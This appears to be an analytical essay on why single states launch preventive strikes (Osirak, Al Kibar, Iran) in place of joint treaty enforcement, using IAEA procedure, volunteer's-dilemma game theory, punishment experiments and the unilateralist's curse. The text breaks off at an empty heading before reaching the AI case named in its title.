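# Preventive Strikes by a Single State in Place of Joint Treaty Enforcement: Osirak, Al Kibar, Iran and the Case of AI

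## Why states leave the punishment of treaty violators to others

An arms-control treaty is an agreement among states to give up a weapon or to stay within limits on it. A state can gain a great deal by cheating if it has the weapon while its neighbours go without. The other parties therefore need a way to leave a violator worse off than if it had complied. They can stop trading with it, freeze its assets abroad or, in the extreme case, attack it. Each of these measures burdens the states that take it. But punishment keeps governments taking the rule seriously, which benefits every state the rule protects, including those that did not help punish the violator.

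A few governments have acted without waiting for the rest. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites across Iran. An attack meant to stop a danger that may arise later is a preventive strike. Here, the striker is the state that carries out the attack, and the violator is the state accused of breaking the rule, whether or not the accusation is correct. The same problem now arises with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who draft treaties to limit it also want to ban something a state could profit from doing in secret, and they have to settle who would act against a state that did it.

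### Free riding on punishment

A public good, such as clean air, is a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Free riding means enjoying such a good while others provide it. A state that builds a forbidden weapon free rides on the restraint of the states that kept their word. Punishment would stop this, but punishment is also a public good, so states are tempted to leave it to others while enjoying the compliance it produces. This is called second-order free riding, and *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, a study of how groups keep their members cooperating, treats it as the standing weakness of punishment as a remedy.

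Suppose ten states trade with an eleventh that starts to build a forbidden weapon, and each of the ten can impose an embargo. An embargo costs the state that imposes it 5 units in lost trade and slows the weapon enough to give each of the ten 2 units of safety. If *k* states impose embargoes, each of them ends up with 2*k* − 5, and each of the others ends up with 2*k*. Each of the ten ends up with 15 if all of them impose embargoes and 0 if none do.

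If nine states join, the tenth gets 15 by joining and 18 by staying out. Staying out is better by 3 however many others join, because joining always brings a state 2 and costs it 5. Ten governments that calculate correctly and consider only their own interest will therefore impose no embargo, and together they forgo 150 units.

The states fail to achieve joint enforcement, in which many states punish a treaty violator together. This is also called collective punishment. In the law of war, that phrase means making a population suffer for what some of its members did, but here it means only that the punishing states act jointly.

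If a fine turned staying out into a loss of 4, states would do better to join, at a net loss of 3. But imposing the fine is also a burden on whoever does it and a benefit to everyone, so states would be inclined to leave that to others too. Within a country, the usual solution is to collect the money for enforcement in advance. Taxpayers fund the police before anyone knows who the next burglar will be, and the tax office pursues those who do not pay. States have no authority above them to collect money from them in this way.

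The arithmetic is a simplification. In laboratory versions of the problem, many people pay to fine free riders even when they gain nothing by it, though they seldom fine those who failed to fine. Governments may feel similar indignation. The example also gives all ten states an equal stake, though the stakes of neighbours and distant countries rarely match. If one state valued the effect of its own embargo at 8 units instead of 2, it would gain 3 by acting alone, and the others would not need to act. When one player's action is enough for everybody, game theorists call the situation a volunteer's dilemma, in which each player prefers that another act.

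### From the inspector to the Security Council

Governments have an elaborate joint procedure for punishing states that break their nuclear commitments. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) promises in Article II not to make or acquire them. In Article III it agrees to safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty sets no penalty for breaking its terms, so governments have to turn to the IAEA's founding document and to the United Nations.

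Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the non-compliance at once and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an article on how the agency should identify such cases, divides the procedure into steps and notes that the last three can be taken in sequence or all at once. In practice, this lets a majority of the Board condemn a state while delaying the point at which the Security Council has to act.

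Each state on the IAEA's Board of Governors has one vote, and the agency's Statute lets a simple majority decide, so no single government can block a finding of non-compliance. But the Board's own penalties go little further than withdrawing the agency's help. Even suspending a member's privileges takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a seat. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state or authorize force, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such a decision. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, says the Board must report non-compliance to the Council, and counts six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year.

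Iran has gone through the procedure twice. The first time, it partly worked. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, the process that raises the share of the isotope U-235, and imposed successive sanctions when Iran refused. *Conflict With Iran*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the economy shrank by 20% between 2011 and 2015 as the sanctions accumulated, and that in 2013 Iranians elected a president who had campaigned on getting them lifted. The nuclear deal followed in 2015. Joint enforcement can therefore get a violator to negotiate, but in this case it took nine years and needed the votes of Russia and China.

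The second attempt has gone worse. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, as Murphy (2025) reported in *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), left "the timing and content" of the Board's report to the Council to be settled later. Israel attacked the next day. A year later, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board still said it was ready to address the question, by a vote of 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions.

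The Board did not send the case to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. By then, a much larger war that the United States and Israel had begun in February was more than six months old. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose the Board's decision.

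One of the 35 members cast no vote in September because it was behind on its dues, according to ABC News in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). States share the cost of inspection through dues, and a member that falls behind can lose its vote. They have no comparable system for sharing the losses from punishment, so each government bears whatever trade or influence it loses by enforcing a sanction.

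The negotiators of the 2015 deal found a way around the veto, at least on paper. Under the deal's "snapback" clause, the old UN sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them suspended, so a permanent member can use its veto to restore sanctions but not to prevent their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in 2025. In September the Council rejected an extension of sanctions relief by 9 votes to 4 with 2 abstentions, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records, and the sanctions took effect again.

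Someone still has to monitor banks and ports for sanctions evasion. The restored sanctions on Iran provided for a panel of experts to report on it, but a year later the panel still had no approved members. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the two countries vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026, although eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for it. The sanctions therefore remain law without UN monitors to report who breaks them. A Russian veto also ended UN monitoring of sanctions against North Korea in March 2024, and a group of states then set up its own team. France is considering a similar team for Iran.

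Second-order free riding explains only part of this record. The eight to eleven abstentions in each Board vote are roughly what one would expect from governments that like the rule but would rather not quarrel with Iran over it, though a government may also abstain because it doubts the case. A veto goes further than withholding help, because it stops the willing states from acting through the Council. Russia's ambassador told the Council that the snapback had been illegal and that the panel had no legal basis. The American deputy ambassador replied, in effect, that the experts would have exposed forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners. Whichever of them is right, the ten-state example needs to be amended, because the 2 units of safety may be zero or less for a state that trades with the violator or counts it as an ally. Dividing the cost of an embargo more fairly will not win that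 state's vote.

### Strikes before an attack and strikes before a danger

A government that has given up on the Council may consider force. Lawyers and strategists distinguish a preemptive strike, which is directed at an enemy about to attack, from a preventive strike, which is directed at a danger that may arise later. Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute at West Point, drawing on the political scientist Scott Silverstone, uses imminence to tell the two apart. Other governments tend to accept preemption as self-defence because no state has to wait for an imminent attack to hit it. When the danger is further off, there is usually still time to negotiate or inspect, and other governments will ask why the striker did not.

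States that carry out preventive strikes seldom call them preventive. Israel defended its 1981 attack on Osirak as self-defence. Berenji (2025) writes in *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* that Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran began a preventive war, since Israel struck while Iran was weak instead of waiting for it to acquire nuclear weapons.

Even a government that looks honestly will find it hard to tell when a nuclear program justifies a strike. If it waits for a successful weapons test, it risks a nuclear reply. If it waits until the violator is weeks or months from having enough material for a bomb, it needs intelligence of a quality it will almost never have. So it strikes earlier to leave a margin for error, and Sullivan argues that with a wide enough margin it can justify bombing a peaceful energy program. He doubts that a clear tipping point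 exists.

This also separates a preventive strike from treaty enforcement, although both are often called enforcement. The IAEA Board has to establish whether a state broke its safeguards agreement, while a state considering a preventive strike has to guess what the other state will do with its program years from now. A state can come quite close to a bomb while declaring all its nuclear material, or hide an old experiment from inspectors when it is nowhere near one.

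Israel took part in all three strikes, but the programs it attacked were at different stages. Berenji calls the Iraqi and Syrian programs nascent. Iran's was advanced and widely dispersed, with much of it deep underground, and it had produced a stock of highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is the isotope U-235, and weapons typically use about 90%.

| Date | Striker | Target | State of the program | Formal joint response |
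|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor near Baghdad, Iraq | Early; reactor bought from France in 1976 and not yet running | None against Iraq; the Security Council condemned the strike |
| 6 September 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar reactor, eastern Syria | Early; reactor undeclared and not yet running | None at the time; in 2011 the IAEA Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty |
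| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, joined by the United States | Nuclear sites across Iran | Advanced; 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% | IAEA finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025; UN sanctions restored in September 2025; report to the Security Council in September 2026 |

A state willing to strike alone could supply the punishment missing from the ten-state example, because it has enough at stake to bear the whole burden while the other nine benefit. But the example assumed that everyone knows who broke the rule and that punishing the violator makes the rest safer. A government that bombs on its own judgment may be wrong on either point, and the other states have to live with the consequences. It is therefore unclear whether a willing striker solves the enforcement problem or replaces it with others.

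## When one state will act alone

An embargo works better the more states join it, but if one air force destroys a reactor, the other governments have nothing left to do. Each government did better by staying out of the embargo, however many others joined. A raid is a volunteer's dilemma, in which a government's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, gave this situation its name and worked out what rational players would do in it. His model shows how a group can fail to stop a violator even when every member would gain by acting alone.

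### Waiting for someone else

Suppose *N* states would each gain *b* if any of them stopped the violator, and a state that acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. A state that acts gets *b* − *c* whatever the others do, while a state that abstains gets *b* if at least one other state acts and 0 if none does.

Each of the *N* outcomes in which exactly one state acts is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no state could do better by changing only its own choice. The volunteer's payoff would fall from *b* − *c* to 0 if it pulled out, and any other state would lose *c* and gain nothing by joining in. But if the states are all alike and cannot make an agreement, nothing singles one of them out as the volunteer.

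Game theorists therefore also look for an equilibrium in which all the players behave the same way. Here that is a mixed equilibrium, in which each state acts with the same probability. The probability can represent other governments' uncertainty about what a state will do, rather than a random choice by that state.

Let *q* be the probability that a given state abstains. The other *N* − 1 states all abstain with probability q^(N−1), so abstaining is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average, while acting is worth b − c. A state leaves its choice open only if the two are worth the same, since otherwise it would simply take the better one. Setting them equal gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and so:

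q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The violator escapes if all *N* states abstain, which happens with probability:

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

| Number of states | Each abstains, c/b = 0.5 | Nobody acts, c/b = 0.5 | Each abstains, c/b = 0.1 | Nobody acts, c/b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

If the burden of acting is half the benefit, two states let the violator escape a quarter of the time and ten states let it escape almost half the time. Each of the ten would act if it knew it was alone, but each extra state gives the others more reason to wait. Psychologists see a similar pattern in emergencies, called diffusion of responsibility, in which a bystander is less likely to help when more people are watching.

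The ten states also waste some effort, since two or more of them act about 17% of the time. In this equilibrium each state gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as if it had acted immediately regardless of the others, so the chance to free-ride gains it nothing.

### The strike condition

A preventive strike buys time. The striker's expected gain is the chance that the strike succeeds, multiplied by the delay in years, multiplied by the value the striker puts on each year. A state acts alone if

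chance of success × delay × value of a year > cost

where the cost includes everything the striker expects to lose, from aircraft to the goodwill of its allies. Take a strike with a 0.8 chance of causing a three-year delay, at a cost of 6 units. A state that values each year at 5 units expects to gain 0.8 × 3 × 5 = 12, which is twice the cost. A state that values each year at 1 unit expects 2.4 and will abstain, even if it is certain that nobody else will strike.

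The threshold in this example is 2.5 units a year. If exactly one state is above it, there is no volunteer's dilemma, because that state knows the others will not act and so acts itself. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson called such groups "privileged" because at least one member wants the shared benefit enough to provide it alone.

The distribution of interests among states can matter more than their total. Suppose one state values a year of delay at 5 and nine others value it at 1 each, for a total of 14. The first state strikes. Now suppose ten states value it at 1.4 each, for the same total. Each would gain 3.36 from a strike but lose 6 by carrying it out, so none strikes, although the ten together would gain 33.6. A danger that moderately worries many states may therefore be less likely to prompt a strike than one that terrifies a single capable neighbour.

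The condition cannot explain why a government bombed a reactor if the bombing is the only evidence that it valued delay highly. A fair test would estimate how much the government valued delay from other evidence, such as the violator's threats or the distance between the two countries.

### Why the keenest state may act least

When two or more states lie above the line, each again has a reason to wait for another to act. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, let costs and benefits differ between players and found that the mixed equilibrium was counterintuitive.

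Suppose a strike by either state would gain A 12 and B 24, and any state that strikes loses 6. For A to be indifferent between striking and abstaining, B must abstain with a probability equal to A's loss divided by its gain, which is 0.5. For B to be indifferent, A must abstain with a probability of 0.25. So A strikes three quarters of the time and B only half the time, although B has twice as much at stake.

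This happens because each player's probability has to keep the *other* player undecided. B wants the violator stopped so badly that it will wait only if A is very likely to act. A needs less reassurance. For any number of players, Diekmann's formula gives player *i*'s probability of abstaining as

q_i = (b_i/c_i) × (product of c_j/b_j over all players)^(1/(N−1))

and this rises as the player's benefit rises or its cost falls. Diekmann's own illustration has three people watching someone drown, only one of whom can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, the two who cannot swim are likelier to jump in. If one player is much better placed than several others, the formula can give a probability above 1, and then no such equilibrium exists.

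Diekmann doubted that people behave like this, with good theoretical reason. The game also has simpler equilibria in which one player acts and the others do not. Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking, argued that they settle on whichever solution stands out, and here the player with the most to gain or the least to lose stands out. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached the same answer with a formal theory for choosing among equilibria. In both accounts the strong player acts and the weak players benefit, which Diekmann calls the "strength of weakness". A state that thinks others will expect the strongest player to act therefore has a reason to play down its own stake.

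The volunteer need not be the strongest player, however. *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, by Myatt and Wallace, models players who repeatedly revise their choices and usually, but not always, pick the better one. A player for whom volunteering was relatively burdensome could eventually become the volunteer if its behaviour was stable enough. A government with a settled habit of striking might therefore keep the role after another government became better able to strike.

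### Single punishers in the laboratory

Diekmann tested the competing predictions on 328 students at the University of Mannheim. Each filled in a questionnaire about a volunteer's dilemma in which the shared benefit was worth 100 points, or ten German marks, and the costs of volunteering varied. He analysed the 301 who showed they understood the payoffs. The two-player results strongly contradicted the mixed equilibrium's prediction.

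| Own cost | Other player's cost | Predicted to abstain (mixed equilibrium) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 16% |
| 80 | 20 | 20% | 93% |

The students with low costs acted, and those with high costs left it to them. The result was less clear in groups of five, where a student with a lower cost than the other four abstained 70% of the time, compared with 72% among students with equal costs. The difference in cost was small, 40 points against 50, and each student chose only once and without a real partner, so they could not learn what the others would do.

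Later experiments gave people that chance and studied punishment directly. Przepiorka (2013), in *Replication data*, describes one that he ran with Diekmann on 120 students in Zurich. When the cost of punishing differed among group members, the students left it to the member whose cost was lowest, without having to discuss it.

*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) gives fuller figures from 216 students. In groups of four, one player could steal 50 units from each of the other three. Any victim could then pay to restore everybody's money. This cost each victim 25 units in equal groups, while in unequal groups it cost one victim 25 and the other two 35. The computer reshuffled the groups after each of 30 rounds, and in the last 15 rounds a punished thief also lost 60 units.

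At least one victim punished the thief in 81% of thefts in the unequal groups and 73% in the equal ones. Exactly one victim did so in 66% of cases in the unequal groups and 50% in the equal ones. With the penalty in force, players stole 21% of the time in unequal groups and 39% in equal ones. The unequal groups did better because everyone could see whose job it was to punish, even though two of their three victims faced higher costs than anyone in the equal groups.

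Diekmann and Przepiorka also ran a version in which punishing a theft cost a victim more than the 50 it recovered. The cost was 55 for every victim in the equal groups, and 55 for one victim and 65 for the others in the unequal groups. A purely selfish player would never punish, but somebody punished 44% of thefts in the equal groups and 60% in the unequal groups, where the victim with the lowest cost usually did it. If governments are anything like these students, one that sees itself as the natural enforcer may strike even when the strike condition does not hold.

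To test the effect of group size, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students play the stealing game with either two or five victims. When all victims faced the same cost of punishing, each punished 47% of the time in the small groups and 24% in the large ones. Victims who could punish at a lower cost than the others did so 88% of the time in the small groups and 73% in the large ones. In the last five rounds before the penalty applied, their rates were closer, at 90% and 84%.

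The model predicted that thieves would escape punishment more often with five equal victims than with two, but they did not. Each of the five victims punished 24% of the time, not the predicted 16%. If victims choose independently, at least one of the five will punish about 75% of the time, compared with about 72% for two victims who each punish 47% of the time. The 0.46 in the table for ten states should therefore count as a warning about a tendency, since real groups may do better.

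One punisher can be enough to keep a group cooperating. *The Evolution of Punishment in n-Player Public Goods Games* (Raihani and Bshary, 2011) uses the volunteer's dilemma to explain how individuals who punish and individuals who never do can coexist. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* (O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt, 2009) compared groups in which everyone could punish with groups in which only one member could. Cooperation rose to the same level in both, but the groups with a single punisher kept more of their earnings because they spent less on punishment.

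These experiments show that people can find a volunteer without a treaty or a vote, but the experiments made this easy. The instructions stated the cost advantages, and 50 units were worth only half a Swiss franc. Many people also choose not to punish. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six games, and the most common strategy was never to punish. Roberts (2013) argues in *When Punishment Pays* that much of the laboratory evidence for punishment comes from set-ups in which punishers could expect to profit from it. That fits the strike condition well enough, but it also means that people may no longer be willing to punish when doing so costs more.

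### Best-shot goods

In the stealing game, any victim could recover the money, and the victims differed only in what it cost them to do so. States also differ in what they can destroy. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by how individual efforts combine. For some goods the efforts add up, as in the embargo example. For weakest-link goods, the smallest effort decides the outcome. A ban on selling a vital component works this way if the violator needs only one willing seller. For best-shot goods, the largest effort decides the outcome, and smaller ones add nothing. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of missile batteries defending a city against one incoming warhead, where it matters only whether the best battery hits.

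A strike on a single reactor comes close to a best-shot good, one whose supply depends on the most capable contributor. If one state's air force has a 0.8 chance of destroying the reactor and nine others could barely damage it, the nine would add almost nothing by joining. This makes a strike attractive to a government that has watched sanctions fail, because one unwilling trading partner can undermine sanctions but cannot undo a successful raid.

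But Hirshleifer showed that free riding tends to be worse for best-shot goods than for goods in which efforts add up, because everyone except the likely best performer has good reason to contribute nothing. Everyone's protection then depends on one state's ability and willingness to act. The best-shot label also fits some targets better than others. Iran had many sites, and two states attacked them in June 2025, so their efforts partly added up.

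### When one mistaken government is enough

Everyone in the stealing game knew who the thief was and what punishing would achieve. Governments have to guess at both, which makes it dangerous that any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who can each take a step that affects them all. Each cares only about the common good and acts on its own judgment. The step will be taken more often than it should be, because a single agent who overestimates its value can take it.

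Suppose a strike would do more harm than good, and five states could each carry it out. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, even if none of them is reckless or greedy. With ten such states, the chance is 65%.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the "winner's curse" at auctions, in which the winner is the person who put the highest value on the item and so has probably paid too much. Similarly, the state that strikes is likely to be the one with the most alarming estimate of the danger.

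A vote would prevent most of these errors. If at least three of the five states had to judge the strike worthwhile, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall from 41% to under 1%. Requiring all five to agree would bring it almost to zero, but would also block many justified strikes. If a strike is worthwhile and each state has a 90% chance of recognizing that, all five will recognize it only 59% of the time, so a unanimity rule would block the strike 41% of the time. The Security Council's five permanent members have such a rule, though they usually cast vetoes out of self-interest and seldom out of honest error.

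These numbers assume that the five governments judge independently. Governments share intelligence, however, and if all five rely on the same report, the chance of a wrong strike is closer to 10% than 41%. A vote would then do little good, because if the report is wrong, the other governments would make the same mistake as the striker. The 41% also assumes that all five states are able to strike. If only one is, the chance of a mistaken strike on a given program is 10%, but if that state judges five different programs, with the same 10% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is again 41%.

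Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity" to discourage acting alone. In its simplest form, the principle is that a government that is alone in favouring action should ask why the others are holding back. How much it should learn from their restraint depends on the reason for it. Suppose a strike is as likely to be worthwhile as not, each of five states judges correctly 90% of the time, and only one favours a strike. If the other four have looked at the evidence and honestly concluded that a strike is a mistake, the odds are 729 to 1 that they are right. If they are keeping quiet because they expect the first state to do the job, it learns nothing from their silence, and the odds are 9 to 1 that the strike is worthwhile.

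The volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse are thus opposite explanations for the same inaction, and a government keen to strike will prefer the first. Other states' private statements, made when they are not trying to avoid sharing the burden, are better evidence of their views than their public silence. But a state that wants someone else to strike may exaggerate the danger even in private.

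*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many useful things have happened because someone acted without permission. This is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for bombing, because other states cannot undo a raid that proves to be a mistake.

### The free driver

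The curse comes from error, but a striker can also judge its own interest correctly and still leave the world worse off. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, examined this problem in climate policy. Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries free ride and cut too little. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might cost around eight billion dollars a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. That country might spray to save its own harvests even if the side effects hurt many others. Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem, since the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone.

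The strike condition has the same gap because it omits the effects on other states. The striker in the earlier example gains 12 and loses 6, for a net gain of 6. If nine other states each lose 2 from the strike, the striker still goes ahead, even though the ten states together are 12 worse off.

Weitzman proposed a vote with a high threshold. He gave a weight of λ to the harm of acting when a country does not want it, and 1 − λ to the harm of not acting when it does. If all states count equally and *s* is the share that wants action, acting does harm of λ × (1 − s) and not acting does harm of (1 − λ) × s. Acting therefore does less harm when *s* is greater than λ. If an unwanted strike is three times as bad as a missed one, λ is 0.75 and more than three quarters of the states should have to agree. Weitzman showed that a supermajority rule of this kind reaches the best joint outcome in his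 model, though he stressed that the model's assumptions were strong.

He thought the free-driver problem might be easier to solve than the free-rider problem, because governments need only decide whether to allow a cheap action, not how to divide a large bill. A strike lacks that advantage because it costs enough that most states want another state to carry it out. Yet one state may be willing to pay the whole cost, and the others then need a way to restrain it. A vote might give or withhold permission, but it would not find a state willing to strike or stop one that was prepared to ignore the result.

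### What the models leave out

In the volunteer's dilemma, one act solves the problem, but a strike may fail or only partly succeed, and even a successful one brings only a temporary delay. When the three years in the example have passed, the striker faces the same decision again. If the violator has meanwhile spread out its equipment, so that a second strike would bring only one year of delay, the expected gain falls to 0.8 × 1 × 5 = 4. That is less than the cost of 6, so the state does not strike again. By then, the other states may have come to rely on its strikes and built nothing to replace them.

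The thief in the laboratory could not retaliate. In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) observed how strangers responded to violations in real life, where violators could retaliate. People did not punish serious violations more than minor ones, and they worried more about retaliation when the violation was more serious. By analogy, states may be least willing to confront the violators that most need stopping. A violator can also respond by working faster. In the example, the strike is worthwhile only if it causes a delay of more than 1.5 years. If an attack persuades a hesitant government to build a bomb it would not otherwise have built, the delay is negative, and every state that hoped to benefit is worse off.

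Both the volunteer's dilemma and the stealing game also assume that bystanders are glad when somebody acts. As with sanctions, some will have reason not to be, and a state that the fighting would harm might even give something up to prevent the strike. To outsiders, its refusal to help looks the same as that of a state waiting for someone else to act.

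## Who decides that a violation justifies force

A state that uses force alone also decides alone that a violation has occurred. When the IAEA Board makes a finding, its 35 member states take part and the accused state can reply. A state acting alone doesn't have to show anyone its evidence, and it has a reason to hide it if the strike depends on surprise. Israel's attack on the Al Kibar reactor shows how such a decision is made, because American officials later described what Israel had told them, how they checked it and why they decided differently.

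### What Israel found in Syria

American intelligence traced contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and Syria back to about 1997, but for years could not determine their purpose. In the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials said that reports in 2005 had pointed to the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria, where satellite pictures then showed a large building near the Euphrates. Analysts could not tell from the outside what the building was for, because it had no visible cooling system and Syria had disguised its shape with thin outer walls and a false roof.

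Israel's intelligence services missed Libya's nuclear program, which the United States and Britain brought to an end in 2003. Dany Shoham, a former Israeli military intelligence analyst, writes in the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) that this failure led Israel to monitor Syria and Iran much more closely.

The decisive evidence came in early March 2007. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reports that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, who was in the city for an IAEA Board meeting. They copied about three dozen colour photographs from his computer. The pictures showed North Korean workers and a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium. Plutonium, the alternative to highly enriched uranium as bomb material,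 forms in a reactor's fuel and has to be extracted in a separate reprocessing plant.

The Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, showed the findings to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March, and Olmert decided to destroy the reactor as soon as possible. In April Dagan took the photographs to Washington.

### How Washington checked the evidence

President George W. Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." The two aims conflict, because checking evidence means showing it to more people. American agencies had wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and they did not want to repeat the mistake.

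Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs with those in satellite pictures. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how the CIA then brought in two teams with opposite instructions. The first was a single private-sector analyst, who had to make the case that the building was a reactor. Without being told where it was, he identified it within days as a North Korean reactor. The second team, made up of senior CIA analysts, had to prove that it was something else. They spent a week considering chemical weapons, rockets and a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad. Their best alternative was that Syria had built a fake reactor, hoping someone would bomb it.

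On 17 June the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built it and low confidence that it was part of a weapons program.

In *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011), Hayden explained that he had told Bush the reactor *was* part of a weapons program, since his analysts could conceive of no other use for it. The judgment was "low confidence" because they had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead and were relying mostly on inference, not because Hayden thought a program unlikely.

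People who took part still disagree about how much that gap should have counted. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden had deliberately framed his presentation to discourage a strike, which Hayden denied. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who had joined the deliberations as officials, called Woodward's account revisionist and misleading in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011). In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis wondered why the failure to find a reprocessing plant had reassured anyone, when Syria might have hidden one.

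### One body of evidence, two decisions

Olmert asked Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush replied that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". He also had reasons that did not depend on the evidence. American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared that a strike would start a war with Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Waterboarding and other 'Decision Points' in Bush's war on terror* reports that Bush, in his memoir, predicted "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning or an announced justification.

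The CIA considered sabotage but thought it unlikely to work. On 12 July Bush chose to send Assad an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members. This would have been joint enforcement backed by the threat of force. Olmert told Bush the next day that Syria would use the talks to stall until the reactor was running. Once it was running, bombing it might contaminate the Euphrates. An ultimatum would also have deprived Israel of surprise.

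The two governments largely agreed about the facts. What separated them was how much doubt each could live with. Let *p* be the probability that a suspicious building belongs to a weapons program, *M* the harm of leaving a real program alone, and *W* the harm of bombing a building that does not belong to one. A strike makes sense to a government when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as

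p > W / (W + M)

A government that considers a missed weapons program nine times as bad as a mistaken strike should act once *p*, the probability that the program exists, passes 10%. A government that considers a mistaken strike three times as bad as a missed program should wait until *p* passes 75%. Two allies with these different views could agree that *p* is 40% and still disagree about whether to strike. Israel regarded a Syrian bomb as a threat to its existence, so its threshold was bound to be low.

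A state that strikes alone therefore sets the standard of proof as well as judging the evidence. The lower its threshold, the more mistakes it will accept. A government that struck at a *p* of exactly 10% would be wrong nine times out of ten and still be acting sensibly by its own values. The accused state and its neighbours would bear much of the harm from those mistakes, and the striking state may leave that harm out of *W*.

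Israel's government was also divided. Defence Minister Ehud Barak wanted to delay so that the army could prepare for a war, and argued that a careful attack soon after the reactor started would not contaminate the river. Olmert suspected Barak of hoping to replace him before the attack. The security cabinet met about half a dozen times in five weeks. On 5 September it voted to strike, with one minister abstaining, and Israel destroyed the reactor that night. Makovsky reports that between ten and three dozen workers died.

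American officials who briefed reporters in 2008 said that Israel had neither asked for nor received American approval to attack Al Kibar. They said the United States had exchanged intelligence with Israel but had not helped it with targeting. Yet Bush never tried to stop the attack, and he promised Olmert that American officials would keep quiet about it. An Israeli general told Makovsky that Olmert took the lack of an American objection as approval.

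### Silence on all sides

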